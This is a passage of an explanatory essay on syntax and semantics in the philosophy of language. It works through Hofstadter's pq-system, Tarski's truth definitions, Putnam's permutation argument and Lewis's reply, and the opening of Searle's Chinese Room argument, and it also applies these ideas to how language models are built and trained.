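# Syntax and semantics in the philosophy of language and the Chinese Room debate

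## What syntax and semantics mean

Syntax and semantics are two ways of studying symbols. Syntax concerns their form, including their shapes, their order, and the rules that build strings of symbols or turn one string into another by form alone. Semantics concerns what symbols refer to, what expressions mean, and the conditions under which sentences are true. Logicians and linguists drew the distinction in the first half of the twentieth century. It entered the philosophy of mind in earnest in 1980, when the American philosopher John Searle used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that a computer program has only syntax, and that syntax is not enough for semantics. The argument is now also applied to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous quantities of text. Since text consists of strings of symbols, it is natural to ask whether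 a system that has only ever handled strings could mean anything by them.

### A formal system with two readings

Syntax is easiest to see where there is nothing else to look at. A formal system is a stock of symbols with rules for forming strings and for deriving new strings from old ones. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented a tiny one, the pq-system, for his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). It has three symbols: the letter p, the letter q and the hyphen. Its axioms (the strings one may write down without deriving them from anything) and its one rule appear in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meaning and Form in Mathematics*, a set of course notes on the book, and come to this:

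- **Axioms.** Take any string of hyphens and call it x. Then `xp-qx-` is an axiom.
- **Rule.** Take any strings of hyphens x, y and z. If `xpyqz` is a theorem, then `xpy-qz-` is a theorem too.

A theorem is any string that is an axiom or can be derived from one by the rule. The letters x, y and z are not part of the system. They stand for strings of hyphens, so one line can supply infinitely many axioms: `-p-q--`, `--p-q---`, `---p-q----` and so on.

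Here is a derivation of `--p---q-----`:

1. `--p-q---` is an axiom (x is two hyphens).
2. `--p--q----` follows from line 1 by the rule (x is two hyphens, y is one, z is three).
3. `--p---q-----` follows from line 2 by the rule (x is two hyphens, y is two, z is four).

Lines 2 and 3 each just add one hyphen before the q and another at the end. A child who could not count could do this, and so could a simple machine. Shape is also enough to show that a string is not a theorem. For example, `--p--q---` is not an axiom, because its middle group has two hyphens, so it could be a theorem only if the rule produced it from `--p-q--`. That string would have to be an axiom, but the only axiom that starts with two hyphens ends with three, so `--p--q---` is not a theorem.

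Most people notice early on that the strings can be read as addition. If a group of hyphens stands for the number of hyphens in it, p for "plus" and q for "equals", then `--p---q-----` means 2 + 3 = 5, and every theorem is a truth of addition. An interpretation is an assignment like this one, of objects and properties to symbols, that makes the strings true or false. Hofstadter calls the match between the theorems and the sums an "isomorphism", a correspondence that preserves structure, and holds that once someone finds one, the symbols "cannot avoid taking on 'meaning' of sorts".

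He then gives a second reading, in which p means "equals" and q means "taken from". The same string now reads "2 equals 3 taken from 5", which is also true, as is every other theorem on this reading. The derivation is the same on both readings, so it cannot depend on p meaning "plus". Bad readings break no rule of the system either. Reading p as "horse" turns the theorems into gibberish, and reading p as "times" and q as "equals" turns this one into the falsehood that 2 × 3 = 5.

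Hofstadter also warns that someone working in the system must stay inside its rules, whatever the interpretation suggests. He calls this the Requirement of Formality. For example, `--p--p--q------` is not a theorem, though anyone used to the addition reading will want it to be, because 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Every axiom has a single p and the rule never adds another, so no theorem has two.

### Reference, sense and truth

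An interpretation of the pq-system gives its symbols reference, the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it stands for. Natural languages also have reference, and speakers use it easily even when they cannot explain what they are doing. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the computer scientist Casey Kennington (2026) describes regularly asking university students what the word "red" means. The question stumps them every time. They suggest that red is a colour or mention wavelengths, yet any small child can pick out the red things in a room.

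Philosophers usually explain reference in terms of truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true and "John McCain was the 44th president of the United States" is false. The sentences differ only in the name, so the names must account for the difference in truth, and the obvious explanation is that they stand for different men. The reference of an expression is then whatever it contributes to the truth or falsity of sentences containing it. A name contributes an object, and a phrase like "is a Democrat" contributes something that takes an object and gives true if the object is a member of the Democratic party and false otherwise.

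The German logician Gottlob Frege saw that there is more to meaning than reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus. If meaning were only reference, "the morning star is the evening star" would be as uninformative as "the morning star is the morning star", but astronomers had to discover that the first is true. Frege concluded that an expression also has a sense, which is roughly the way it presents its reference. Reports of belief provide a firmer argument. Suppose, to use an example from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" then have the same reference, because they apply to the same creatures. But John may believe that all animals with hearts have hearts and have no opinion about their kidneys. Replacing one phrase with the other in a report of what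 John believes can therefore make a true report false. Since the two phrases share their reference, some other difference between them must explain the change.

Sentences have senses too, and Frege thought speakers construct them out of the senses of the parts. That is how people understand sentences they have never seen or heard before. The meaning of a sentence also depends on its syntax. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same words, and a reader needs the arrangement to know who loves whom. Linguists use the term compositionality for the general principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

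The Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave truth an exact treatment. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) describes semantics as dealing with relations between expressions and the objects they refer to. He counts truth as a semantic notion because whether a sentence is true depends on what those objects are like. He requires any definition of truth to imply that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and to imply the matching statement for every other sentence of the language. The quotation marks form a name for the sentence, and the words after "if and only if" state the condition the world has to meet for it to be true.

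A language has infinitely many sentences, so nobody can write the conditions out one at a time. Tarski's solution was to give conditions for the simplest cases and then a clause for each way of building something longer. Add the word "and" to the pq-system, and two clauses will do:

1. `xpyqz`, where x, y and z are strings of hyphens, is true if and only if the number of hyphens in x plus the number in y equals the number in z.
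2. "F and G" is true if and only if F is true and G is true.

By clause 2, `--p---q----- and -p-q---` is true only if both halves are. By clause 1, the first half is true, since 2 + 3 = 5, and the second is false, since 1 + 1 is not 3, so the whole is false. These two clauses determine whether any number of strings joined with "and" is true. Real languages need more, because they contain words like "every" and phrases like "x is greater than y", which is neither true nor false until x and y stand for something. Tarski therefore first defined a slightly more general notion, that of objects satisfying a phrase, and then defined truth in terms of it. The clause for "and" is the same in that version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* shows.

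That entry also traces a shift in how logicians use the idea. Tarski's original 1933 paper dealt almost entirely with languages whose sentences already had fixed meanings. In 1956 he and Robert Vaught published the version now in general use, in which some symbols have no fixed meaning and acquire one only when a logician applies them to a particular structure. Mathematicians treat the plus sign this way when they let it stand for different operations in different settings. In this version, a sentence is true or false under an interpretation. For example, `--p---q-----` is true if clause 1 uses "plus" and false if it uses "times".

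Being a theorem and being true are therefore different properties. We show that a string is a theorem by producing a derivation and looking at hyphens, but to show that it is true we need the clauses, and clause 1 concerns numbers. The string `-p-q---` is a sentence because it has the right form, but it is false on the addition reading and has no derivation. Even in a system this small, syntax determines both which strings are sentences and which strings can be derived from which. Tarski calls a language formalized when a description of its structure refers only to the form of its expressions.

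### Signs, speakers and grammar

The pq-system involves only hyphens and numbers, and nobody uses it to communicate. The American philosopher Charles Morris wanted a theory that would cover every kind of sign, including words and gestures. In *Foundations of the Theory of Signs*, Morris (1938) starts from a three-place relation in which one thing is a sign of another, for some interpreter, to the extent that its presence leads the interpreter to take account of the other thing. When a dog hears a certain sound and starts to hunt chipmunks, the sound is the sign, the chipmunks are what it signifies, and the dog is the interpreter. Morris used this relation to distinguish three studies. Semantics studies the relation of signs to the objects they apply to, pragmatics studies their relation to interpreters, and syntax (which he called "syntactics") studies their formal relations to one another.

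Kennington illustrates pragmatics with an example in which someone is hammering nails into an expensive coffee table and you shout "What are you doing?" The words form a question about an activity, but you are conveying that the hammering is unwelcome and should stop. To understand that, a hearer has to know about you, the table and the occasion.

In Morris's scheme, a sound or a mark is a sign only because some interpreter takes it as one, so anyone who tries to get meaning from marks alone must do without the interpreter that Morris included. A sign can also be about a kind of object even if no actual object of that kind is there. For example, a person may reach into the icebox for an apple when it contains none. Morris called the kind of object the sign's designatum and the actual object its denotatum, and held that every sign has a designatum but some have no denotatum.

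The best-known demonstration that a sentence can be grammatical without making sense is the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Its adjectives come before their noun, its plural verb agrees with the noun, and its adverb comes at the end. Each word means something, but the combination is nonsense, because nothing green is colourless, and ideas have no colour and do not sleep. The same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", also make no sense, but English speakers hear at once that they are ungrammatical too.

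Linguists disagree about how much the example proves. Chomsky's followers take it to support the autonomy of syntax, the thesis that grammar is a self-contained system that does not depend on meaning. Their opponents reply with constructions whose grammar seems to depend on what the words mean. The example does not refute them, because it shows only that a string can be grammatical and still make no sense, not that meaning never affects grammar.

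Chomsky was also arguing against statistical models of language, which have since become topical. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a statistical model of his day could rate the sentence and its reversal as equally remote from English. He inferred that being grammatical is different from being frequent. That distinction still holds, but his pessimism about whether statistics could ever yield grammar has held up less well, since the predictions of current language models do respond to abstract grammatical structure.

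### What an expression means, and what makes it mean that

Clause 1 of the truth definition pairs groups of hyphens with numbers, but it doesn't explain why the hyphens stand for numbers. They do because Hofstadter proposed it and his readers went along. The philosopher David Lewis drew this distinction in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes with approval. He separated the description of a language as an abstract system, in which symbols go with aspects of the world, from the description of the psychological and social facts that make this system the one some population uses. He wrote that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics."

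The first topic is semantics. The second is now called metasemantics, the theory of what makes an expression have the meaning it has. The encyclopedia compares them to two questions an anthropologist could ask about table manners. She might ask which acts a community counts as polite and which as rude, or how any group comes to have one code of manners and not another. She could answer the first question completely and still have no idea how to answer the second.

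Words work in the same way. The recent English word "sus" means suspicious, which is a semantic fact that a dictionary can record. Kennington notes that no committee chose this meaning; young people started saying the word and it caught on. A metasemantic theory would have to state which facts about those young people gave the word its meaning, whether their intentions, their habits of use, the things they were pointing at when they said it, or something else. Philosophers disagree about this far more than they disagree about what "sus" means. The same two questions, what something means and what makes it mean that, also arise for maps, pictures and states of mind.

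"Can syntax produce semantics?" is a metasemantic question. The question is whether symbols could mean something in virtue of facts about their forms and the rules by which some system handles them. Two people can agree on the meaning of every sentence a machine prints and still disagree about whether anything in the machine makes the sentences mean that, or whether they get their meaning entirely from the people who wrote the training text and the people who read the output. Even an exact truth definition therefore cannot settle the matter. Clause 1 uses the English word "plus", which its reader already understands, and doesn't explain how anybody came to understand it. Millière and Buckner make the corresponding point about current systems, that the dispute over whether their output has meaning, and even which evidence bears on it, depends on one's metasemantic theory.

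### Programs and language models

A computer program, in the sense that matters for this debate, is a finite set of rules for changing marks into other marks. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University give a small case, an expression in a notation that puts the operation first:

`(* (+ 4 3) (- 9 7))` ⇒ `(* 7 (- 9 7))` ⇒ `(* 7 2)` ⇒ `14`

At each arrow, a shorter piece replaces a bracketed one. People read the first line as "add 4 and 3, subtract 7 from 9, and multiply the results", but a device could carry out the steps with a table that pairs the shape `(+ 4 3)` with the shape `7`. As in the pq-system, the rules apply to marks by their form, and the arithmetic is an interpretation under which the last mark is the right answer to the first. The only real difference is that the pq-system only permits steps, so a person has to choose among them, while a program fixes which step comes next.

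A language model is also a program running on a computer, though nobody wrote its rules for English. It is an artificial neural network, which Millière and Buckner describe as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The program first divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and turns each token into a row of numbers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the result on. In the transformer, the design that most language models use, a mechanism called attention also lets the numbers for one token depend on those for others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can make the numbers for "it" depend on those for "class".

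The program's final output is the probability that each token on the list comes next, given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a very high probability. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer string.

Training sets the weights, which start out useless. The training procedure gives the network a stretch of real text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting network continues text well but answers questions poorly, so companies train it further on examples of helpful conversation and on human judgements of which replies are better.

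The engineers wrote the rules for multiplying and adding numbers and for adjusting weights, but no rule that makes a plural noun take a plural verb or connects "Paris" with "France". If the trained network follows any such rules, it acquired them in training, and researchers have to experiment on it to find out which ones. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes what the first stage of training rewards, but Millière and Buckner warn against treating it as a full description of what the trained network does, a mistake they call the redescription fallacy.

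## How proof can mirror truth without fixing what symbols refer to

In the pq-system, a rule about hyphens yields only truths about addition. Logicians have shown more generally that, for a language rich enough to express most of mathematics, rules about form alone can produce exactly the conclusions that follow from given premises. By the 1970s this had convinced many philosophers and psychologists that thinking might be a formal process. But the logicians' result holds for every interpretation of the symbols, so it cannot determine what they refer to.

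### Derivability and consequence

The language is first-order logic. Its sentences consist of names, predicates (symbols that apply to objects, as "is mortal" does), variables like x, and words such as "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some". Here is a short derivation:

1. `for every x, if Hx then Mx` is a premise.
2. `Hs` is a premise.
3. `if Hs then Ms` follows from line 1, by a rule that allows one to drop "for every x" and put a name in place of x.
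4. `Ms` follows from lines 2 and 3, by a rule that allows anyone who has `if P then Q` and also has P to write Q.

Most readers will take H as "is human", M as "is mortal" and s as Socrates, but the rules depend only on the symbols' shapes. Logicians write `Γ ⊢ φ` when there is a derivation like this one, that is, a finite list of sentences ending in φ, each of which is in the set of premises Γ or comes from earlier lines by a rule. The symbol ⊢ therefore expresses a syntactic relation.

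The matching semantic relation, `Γ ⊨ φ`, holds when every interpretation that makes all the sentences in Γ true also makes φ true. An interpretation here has a domain, which can be any collection of at least one object, and assigns an object from the domain to each name and a set of objects from the domain to each predicate. `Hs` is true on an interpretation if the object it assigns to `s` is in the set it assigns to `H`.

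Line 4 follows from lines 1 and 2 in this sense. Whatever the sets and the object may be, if everything in H's set is also in M's set, and the object named by `s` is in H's set, then that object is in M's set. By contrast, `Hs` does not follow from line 1 and `Ms`. If `s` names a dog and the other readings stay the same, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, and one such interpretation is enough to show that `Hs` does not follow.

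The two relations coincide, which is a substantial discovery because their definitions are quite different. The relation ⊢ concerns lists of strings, while ⊨ concerns all possible domains, including infinite ones. Soundness is the fact that if `Γ ⊢ φ` then `Γ ⊨ φ`. Its proof is a routine check that each rule, applied to sentences true on some interpretation, gives a sentence true on the same interpretation. A derivation of any length therefore cannot lead from truth to falsehood.

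Completeness is the converse claim that if `Γ ⊨ φ` then `Γ ⊢ φ`. Kurt Gödel proved it in 1929, and Leon Henkin later found the proof that most textbooks now use. Suppose there is no derivation of φ from Γ. Then no contradiction can be derived from Γ together with "not φ", because the rules would turn any such derivation into a derivation of φ from Γ. Henkin built an interpretation that makes all of these sentences true. He enlarged the collection, adding new names where necessary, until it contained every sentence or its negation, and then used the names themselves as the domain. Each name refers to itself, and `M` applies to exactly those names t for which the collection contains `Mt`. This interpretation makes everything in Γ true and φ false, so φ does not follow from Γ.

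On Henkin's interpretation, then, `s` refers to the letter s. It satisfies the premises just as well as an interpretation involving Socrates does.

### Why the result appealed to theorists of the mind

In *Semantic engines*, the American philosopher John Haugeland (1981) describes symbols in a formal system as leading two lives, one as meaningless counters in a game and one as expressions with meanings. If the system is sound, meaning that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, then anyone who looks after the syntax will find that "the semantics will take care of itself". A machine can follow these rules by the symbols' shapes alone, so it can reliably derive truths from truths without using their meanings.

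Haugeland thought this dissolved an old puzzle. People draw conclusions because of what their thoughts mean, which seems to require something in the head that grasps those meanings and reasons with them. But that inner reader would be a little person whose own thinking would need explaining. In a sound formal system, each step depends only on the symbols' forms, which a physical mechanism can detect, yet the steps fit the symbols' meanings. Haugeland calls an automatic system of this kind a semantic engine, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On Haugeland's account, the basic idea of cognitive science is that people are semantic engines.

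Jerry Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, turned the idea into a constraint on psychology called the formality condition. He held that mental processes operate on representations in the head and depend only on their formal properties. Truth, reference and meaning are not formal properties, so they cannot affect how a mental process runs.

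His argument for the condition resembles Frege's argument about the morning star. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. He would court her if he thought of her as "Jocasta", but not if he thought of her as "my Mum", although both expressions refer to the same woman. Reference therefore cannot explain the difference in his behaviour, but the difference in form between the two representations can.

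Fodor illustrates what the condition leaves out with a machine that answers baseball questions. Asked which National League pitcher had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, the machine types "Robin Roberts, who won 28." A programmer may interpret this as a statement about Roberts, but the interpretation has no effect on the machine's computations. Yet when Fodor himself thinks that Roberts won 28, he is thinking about Roberts. If formal operations do not make that so, something else must, and he supposes it is some fact about how he and Roberts are causally situated in the world. He doubted that psychologists would ever have a workable science of such facts. Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory of mind, thus held that formal processes explain behaviour but not reference.

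Other versions of the theory were less careful, at least as Searle tells it. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002), the text of an address he gave in 1990, he reconstructs what he calls the Primal Story. It starts from two results about computation:

- According to the Church–Turing thesis, some Turing machine (an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) can carry out any algorithm.
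- Turing proved that a single universal machine can simulate every other Turing machine.

Searle rejects the following argument, though he tries to make it as attractive as he can. A universal machine can carry out any algorithm. Some of what people do, such as long division, is plainly algorithmic, so perhaps the brain is a universal machine and much else in the mind is algorithmic too. Programs are purely syntactical, which raises the question of where meaning comes in. The proposed answer is that, as proof theory shows, syntactic relations between sentences mirror, within known limits, the semantic relations between the propositions they express. So if the proof theory is right, nothing more is needed to account for meaning. The mathematical parts of the argument are sound, but the problem lies in this last step.

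### What the motto presupposes

Haugeland's motto applies to a formal system that already has an interpretation on which its axioms are true. Truth-preserving rules ensure that anything derived from those axioms is also true on that interpretation, but they don't make `s` refer to Socrates.

A proof can't fix what its symbols refer to, because ⊨ is defined over all interpretations. The derivation of `Ms` is equally valid if `s` names the number 18, H means "is a multiple of nine" and M means "is a multiple of three". It is also valid if `s` names the Moon, H means "is made of cheese" and M means "is edible", since validity doesn't require true premises. Completeness guarantees a derivation only for conclusions that are true on every interpretation that makes the premises true, so a completeness proof can't single out one of those interpretations.

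A defender of the motto may answer that in practice very few interpretations make sense of what a system does. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as `84-1×5=`, which is nonsense as ordinary arithmetic. There are over a trillion ways to shuffle the ordinary meanings of its fifteen symbols among them. On one scheme the string means 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9, which has the form of an equation but is false, as are the machine's other outputs. On another, `8` still stands for 8 but `4` means "minus", `-` stands for 4, `1` means "equals", `×` stands for 3, `5` means "plus" and `=` stands for 1, so the string means 8 − 4 = 3 + 1. Every other output Haugeland lists comes out true too. The scheme also lets us predict outputs. If the machine prints `7401`, which means "9 − 6 =", the next symbol should be `×`, which stands for 3.

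Haugeland argues that such a scheme is not just one among many, because it connects the symbols with numbers closely enough to support inferences in both directions, whereas a reading that makes nearly everything false is hardly a reading at all. This seems to be the right way to choose among the trillion schemes he considers. But those schemes all use the same fifteen familiar meanings, and nothing in the machine restricts an interpreter to those.

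Haugeland also saw that truth is too weak a standard outside mathematics. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, the false reply "Chicago" makes more sense than the true reply that 2 + 7 = 9. Questions, commands and jokes are not true or false. The rules of a conversing machine would have to preserve something more like good sense (Haugeland tentatively suggests "nonasininity"), and no one had a theorem about that. So even as a claim about inference, the motto has solid mathematical support only where truth is all that matters.

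### A gap between truth and proof

Even in mathematics, proof does not capture all of truth. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to formal systems that contain a modest amount of arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, there is a sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove.

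The proof is easiest to follow for a system whose theorems are all true. Gödel assigned a number to every sentence and every derivation, so that statements about derivations could be expressed as statements about numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical sentence, usually called G, that is true if and only if G has no derivation in the system. If G had a derivation, it would be a false theorem, contrary to our assumption. G therefore has no derivation, so it is true. Its negation is therefore false and is not a theorem either. If G is added as an axiom, the enlarged system has another sentence of the same kind.

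The incompleteness theorem does not conflict with the completeness theorem, despite their names. Completeness means that everything that follows from the axioms has a derivation, while incompleteness means that some truths of arithmetic do not follow from the axioms. Since G has no derivation, completeness implies that there is an interpretation on which the axioms are true and G is false. Its domain contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by further objects. Mathematicians wrote the axioms to describe the ordinary numbers, but the axioms do not exclude these further objects.

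Haugeland mentions the theorem in a note and reports that most people agree it makes no difference to cognitive science, though he names the philosopher J. R. Lucas as a possible dissenter. Lucas argued that minds are not machines because a human being can see that G is true where the machine cannot prove it. But a person can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and it is doubtful that anyone knows this of whatever system might describe their own reasoning. Incompleteness does show that, so long as a machine can check the proofs, no choice of axioms will make the theorems coincide with the truths of arithmetic.

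### Putnam's permutation argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even if someone could get round Gödel's theorem and list every true sentence of a language, provable or not, the list would not settle what the words refer to. His argument in *Models and Reality* (Putnam 1980) relies on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which concerns the sizes of the domains on which a collection of sentences can be true. A simpler version needs only a permutation, a way of shuffling the objects in a domain so that each object goes to one place and each place gets one object.

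A domain contains three objects: a cat called Nana, a dog called Rex, and a cherry. The language has two names, `n` for Nana and `r` for Rex, and one predicate, `C`, ordinarily read as "is a cat". A permutation maps Nana to the cherry, Rex to Nana, and the cherry to Rex. The permuted interpretation replaces each symbol's ordinary referent with what the permutation maps it to.

| Symbol | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
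|---|---|---|
| `n` | Nana | the cherry |
| `r` | Rex | Nana |
| `C` | applies to Nana only | applies to the cherry only |

The sentences can be checked one at a time:

- `Cn` is true on the ordinary interpretation, because Nana is a cat. It is true on the permuted one, because the cherry is among the things `C` now applies to.
- `Cr` is false on the ordinary interpretation, because Rex is not a cat. It is still false on the permuted one, where `r` names Nana and `C` applies only to the cherry.
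- `for some x, Cx` is true on both, and `for every x, Cx` is false on both. Exactly one of the three objects has `C` each time.
- `n = r` is false on both, since the shuffle never sends two objects to the same place.

The language has infinitely many sentences, so the argument must be general, and Tarski's method of clauses makes this possible. An object has `C` on the ordinary interpretation if and only if its replacement has `C` on the permuted one, so the simplest sentences keep their truth values. The truth of a sentence with "not", "and" or "if" depends only on the truth of its parts, so it cannot change unless theirs does. A sentence beginning "for every x" is true if all three objects pass a check. Each object passes on the ordinary interpretation if and only if its replacement passes on the permuted one, and the three replacements are again the three objects, so the result is the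 same. Therefore every sentence of the language, however long, keeps its truth value.

There are six ways to arrange three objects, one of which leaves every object in place. Each of the other five gives this tiny language an interpretation that makes the same sentences true as the ordinary one but changes what some of the symbols refer to. With ten objects, all named, there would be more than three million such interpretations.

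Haugeland's machine can be reinterpreted in the same way. Suppose `8` stands for 3 and `×` for 8, and the signs for the operations change meaning to compensate, so that "plus" becomes an unfamiliar operation that gives the results addition would have given before the exchange. Every output is still true. The ordinary reading is more natural to us, but the truth of the outputs doesn't explain why.

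According to *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, a summary on PhilPapers by the philosopher Tim Button, Putnam did not himself accept radical indeterminacy of reference, the idea that words refer to nothing in particular. He used it to challenge metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory, one that passed every test anyone could devise, might be false. He argued that if truth were a correspondence between words and a mind-independent world, there would be far too many correspondences to choose from, and some of them would make the ideal theory true.

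### Causes, natural properties and "just more theory"

The obvious reply is that `n` refers to Nana because Nana, not the cherry, causes people to use it. Causal theories of content develop this idea in detail. If reference requires such a causal connection, the permuted interpretation is ruled out.

Putnam replied that proposing a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". We can illustrate this by adding the word `n` itself to the domain as a fourth object, named `w`, and adding a two-place predicate `K` for "causes people to use". `Knw` is then true, and means that Nana causes people to use `n`. If we permute the objects as before but leave the word `n` in place, `K` holds between the cherry and the word, and `Knw` is still true. The sentence meant to rule out the cherry as the referent of `n` has been reinterpreted along with the rest. The word "causes" is one more symbol,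 and it cannot give a definite referent to anything else unless it already has one.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, regarded the conclusion as incredible and located the mistake in the step that replaces a constraint with a theory of that constraint. The causal theorist proposes that an interpretation should assign to `n` the thing that actually causes people to use `n`, not that it should make some sentences about causation come out true. The cherry does not cause people to use `n`, and assigning a new set of pairs to `K` does not change that.

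Putnam's defender can ask what "actually causes" refers to in that reply, and will ask the same of any further answer. Lewis grants that the defender can never lose under these rules. He compares this to arguing with a sceptic about knowledge, and observes that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". A theory of reference may be correct, and its own words may refer in the way it describes, even though nobody can establish this without using words.

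I find this persuasive on the narrow point, because a causal connection differs from a sentence about it. But Lewis concedes that if people fixed reference purely by deciding how to use their words, any constraint would exist only because they had stipulated it, and a stipulation really would be more theory. He concludes that what people say and think does not settle what they refer to, or even how it is to be settled, so the world has to contribute.

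Lewis preferred to treat causal connections as part of the description that speakers associate with a word. By his own account, this makes them part of the theory being interpreted, so he looked for the constraint on reference in the referents themselves. Most collections of things are arbitrary, but a few are "carved at the joints", with boundaries that mark real similarities and differences in nature. These are more eligible to be what a word refers to. The correct interpretation best balances making what people say come out true with assigning eligible referents to their words.

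In the cat and cherry example, Lewis's appeal to natural properties cannot favor the ordinary interpretation while `C` is the only predicate, since being a cherry is as natural a property as being a cat. Adding a predicate `F` for "has fur" changes this. `F` ordinarily applies to Nana and Rex, but on the permuted interpretation it applies to the cherry and Nana. It is hard to think of any natural property that a cherry shares with a cat but not with a dog, so the permuted interpretation is now less natural than the ordinary one. With thousands of predicates, a wholesale permutation would be far less natural.

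The solution requires natural properties that don't depend on how anyone classifies things. Putnam called this talk "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physics claims to discover such properties, and that anyone who takes physics at face value should accept them. He also raised the worry that the most natural properties are presumably ones like mass and charge, yet people had words for cats and stones long before they had words for those. His answer is that ordinary words get the referents that do best on balance, and being a cat is still far more natural than most alternatives. He accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. For instance, to use Quine's example, it is unclear whether naturalness can determine that a word refers to rabbits rather than to undetached rabbit parts.

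### What the logic settles and what it leaves open

These replies give different accounts of what fixes reference, but both place it outside the formal system. Neither causes nor natural properties appear among the shapes of symbols or the rules for rearranging them. Lewis and Putnam can therefore agree on the logical result that, for any first-order language and any interpretation of it on which some name or predicate treats two objects differently, another interpretation makes exactly the same sentences true. Derivations depend only on form, which is the same on both interpretations, so no facts about which strings are sentences, which are derivable from which, or even which are true will single out one of the two.

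This is one reason people take Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics to be a logical truth. The lecture notes *Searle: Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* summarize the reason by saying that one syntactical system admits infinitely many semantics, which is correct as a claim about formal systems.

Even if formal rules do not fix what symbols refer to, a physical system running a program may still have states with content. Unlike the pq-system, a computer is a physical object with a history and connections to other objects, and a formal description omits nearly all of that. If a causal connection with cats helps to fix what a word refers to, a machine might have such a connection, and the permutation argument does not show whether it does. The argument also does not affect theories on which meaning consists in patterns of inference rather than reference, because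 a permutation leaves every such pattern intact.

There is also reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions about machines from the logic, because the same argument may apply to brains. Putnam applied it to "mentalese", the inner language in which, according to many cognitive psychologists, the brain computes. If the brain's grasp of this language consists entirely in a program for using it, and a program refers only to what is inside the computer, then none of our concepts refers determinately to anything outside. Someone who takes the argument to show that computers cannot refer must therefore explain why brains can. They could say that thinking is not computation, or that brains compute but also have the right connections with the world. The second explanation could also apply to some computers.

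## The Chinese Room and Searle's premises

A formal system is only a set of permitted moves with symbols, and logic leaves open what those symbols refer to. Searle imagined making such moves himself, working by hand through a computer program that answers questions in Chinese, and asked whether this would give him any understanding of Chinese.

### Hamburgers and squiggles

Searle argued against a view he named strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands language and has other mental states, and that its program explains how people understand. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

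In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In another, he is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip. Neither story mentions whether he ate it, but people infer that he didn't in the first and did in the second. Schank's program could give the same answers because it contained a representation of what people generally know about restaurants, which Schank called a script. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as SAM (Script Applier Mechanism).

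Searle then imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing is just "meaningless squiggles" to him. People outside give him three batches of it, along with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another, and for handing back certain symbols in response to the third batch. Those people have names for all of this, which he doesn't know:

| What the man in the room has | What the people outside call it |
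|---|---|
| The first batch of Chinese writing | A script |
| The second batch | A story |
| The third batch | Questions |
| The symbols he hands back | Answers to the questions |
| The rules in English | The program |

The rules connect formal symbols, where "formal" means only that he can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes. For example, he might have to look for a certain squiggle in the first batch and, if a certain squoggle follows it, copy out a third shape. He understands the rules, since they are in English, but none of them includes the meaning of a Chinese symbol. Eventually the programmers write the rules so well, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

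The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. A reader outside would find his answers equally good in both languages. But he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas all he knows about the Chinese symbols is which shapes go with which.

Searle argues against both halves of strong AI. He runs the program without understanding Chinese, and a computer running it has nothing that he lacks, so the computer doesn't understand Chinese either. Since the program can run without any understanding, it cannot be a sufficient explanation of understanding. He is more careful about whether it might be part of the explanation. Perhaps people who understand English are also manipulating formal symbols, only more of them. He finds this incredible, but admits that he has not shown it to be false.

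Some early critics objected that the symbols in the room have meaning because they are Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answered by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. The characters on the paper are about hamburgers only because Chinese speakers read them that way, so their intentionality is derived. A person's thought about a hamburger doesn't need a reader, so its intentionality is original (Searle calls it "intrinsic"). Searle asks whether running the program could give anything original intentionality.

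### Who would do the understanding?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses the case against strong AI into what it calls the narrow argument:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
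3. Therefore strong AI is false.

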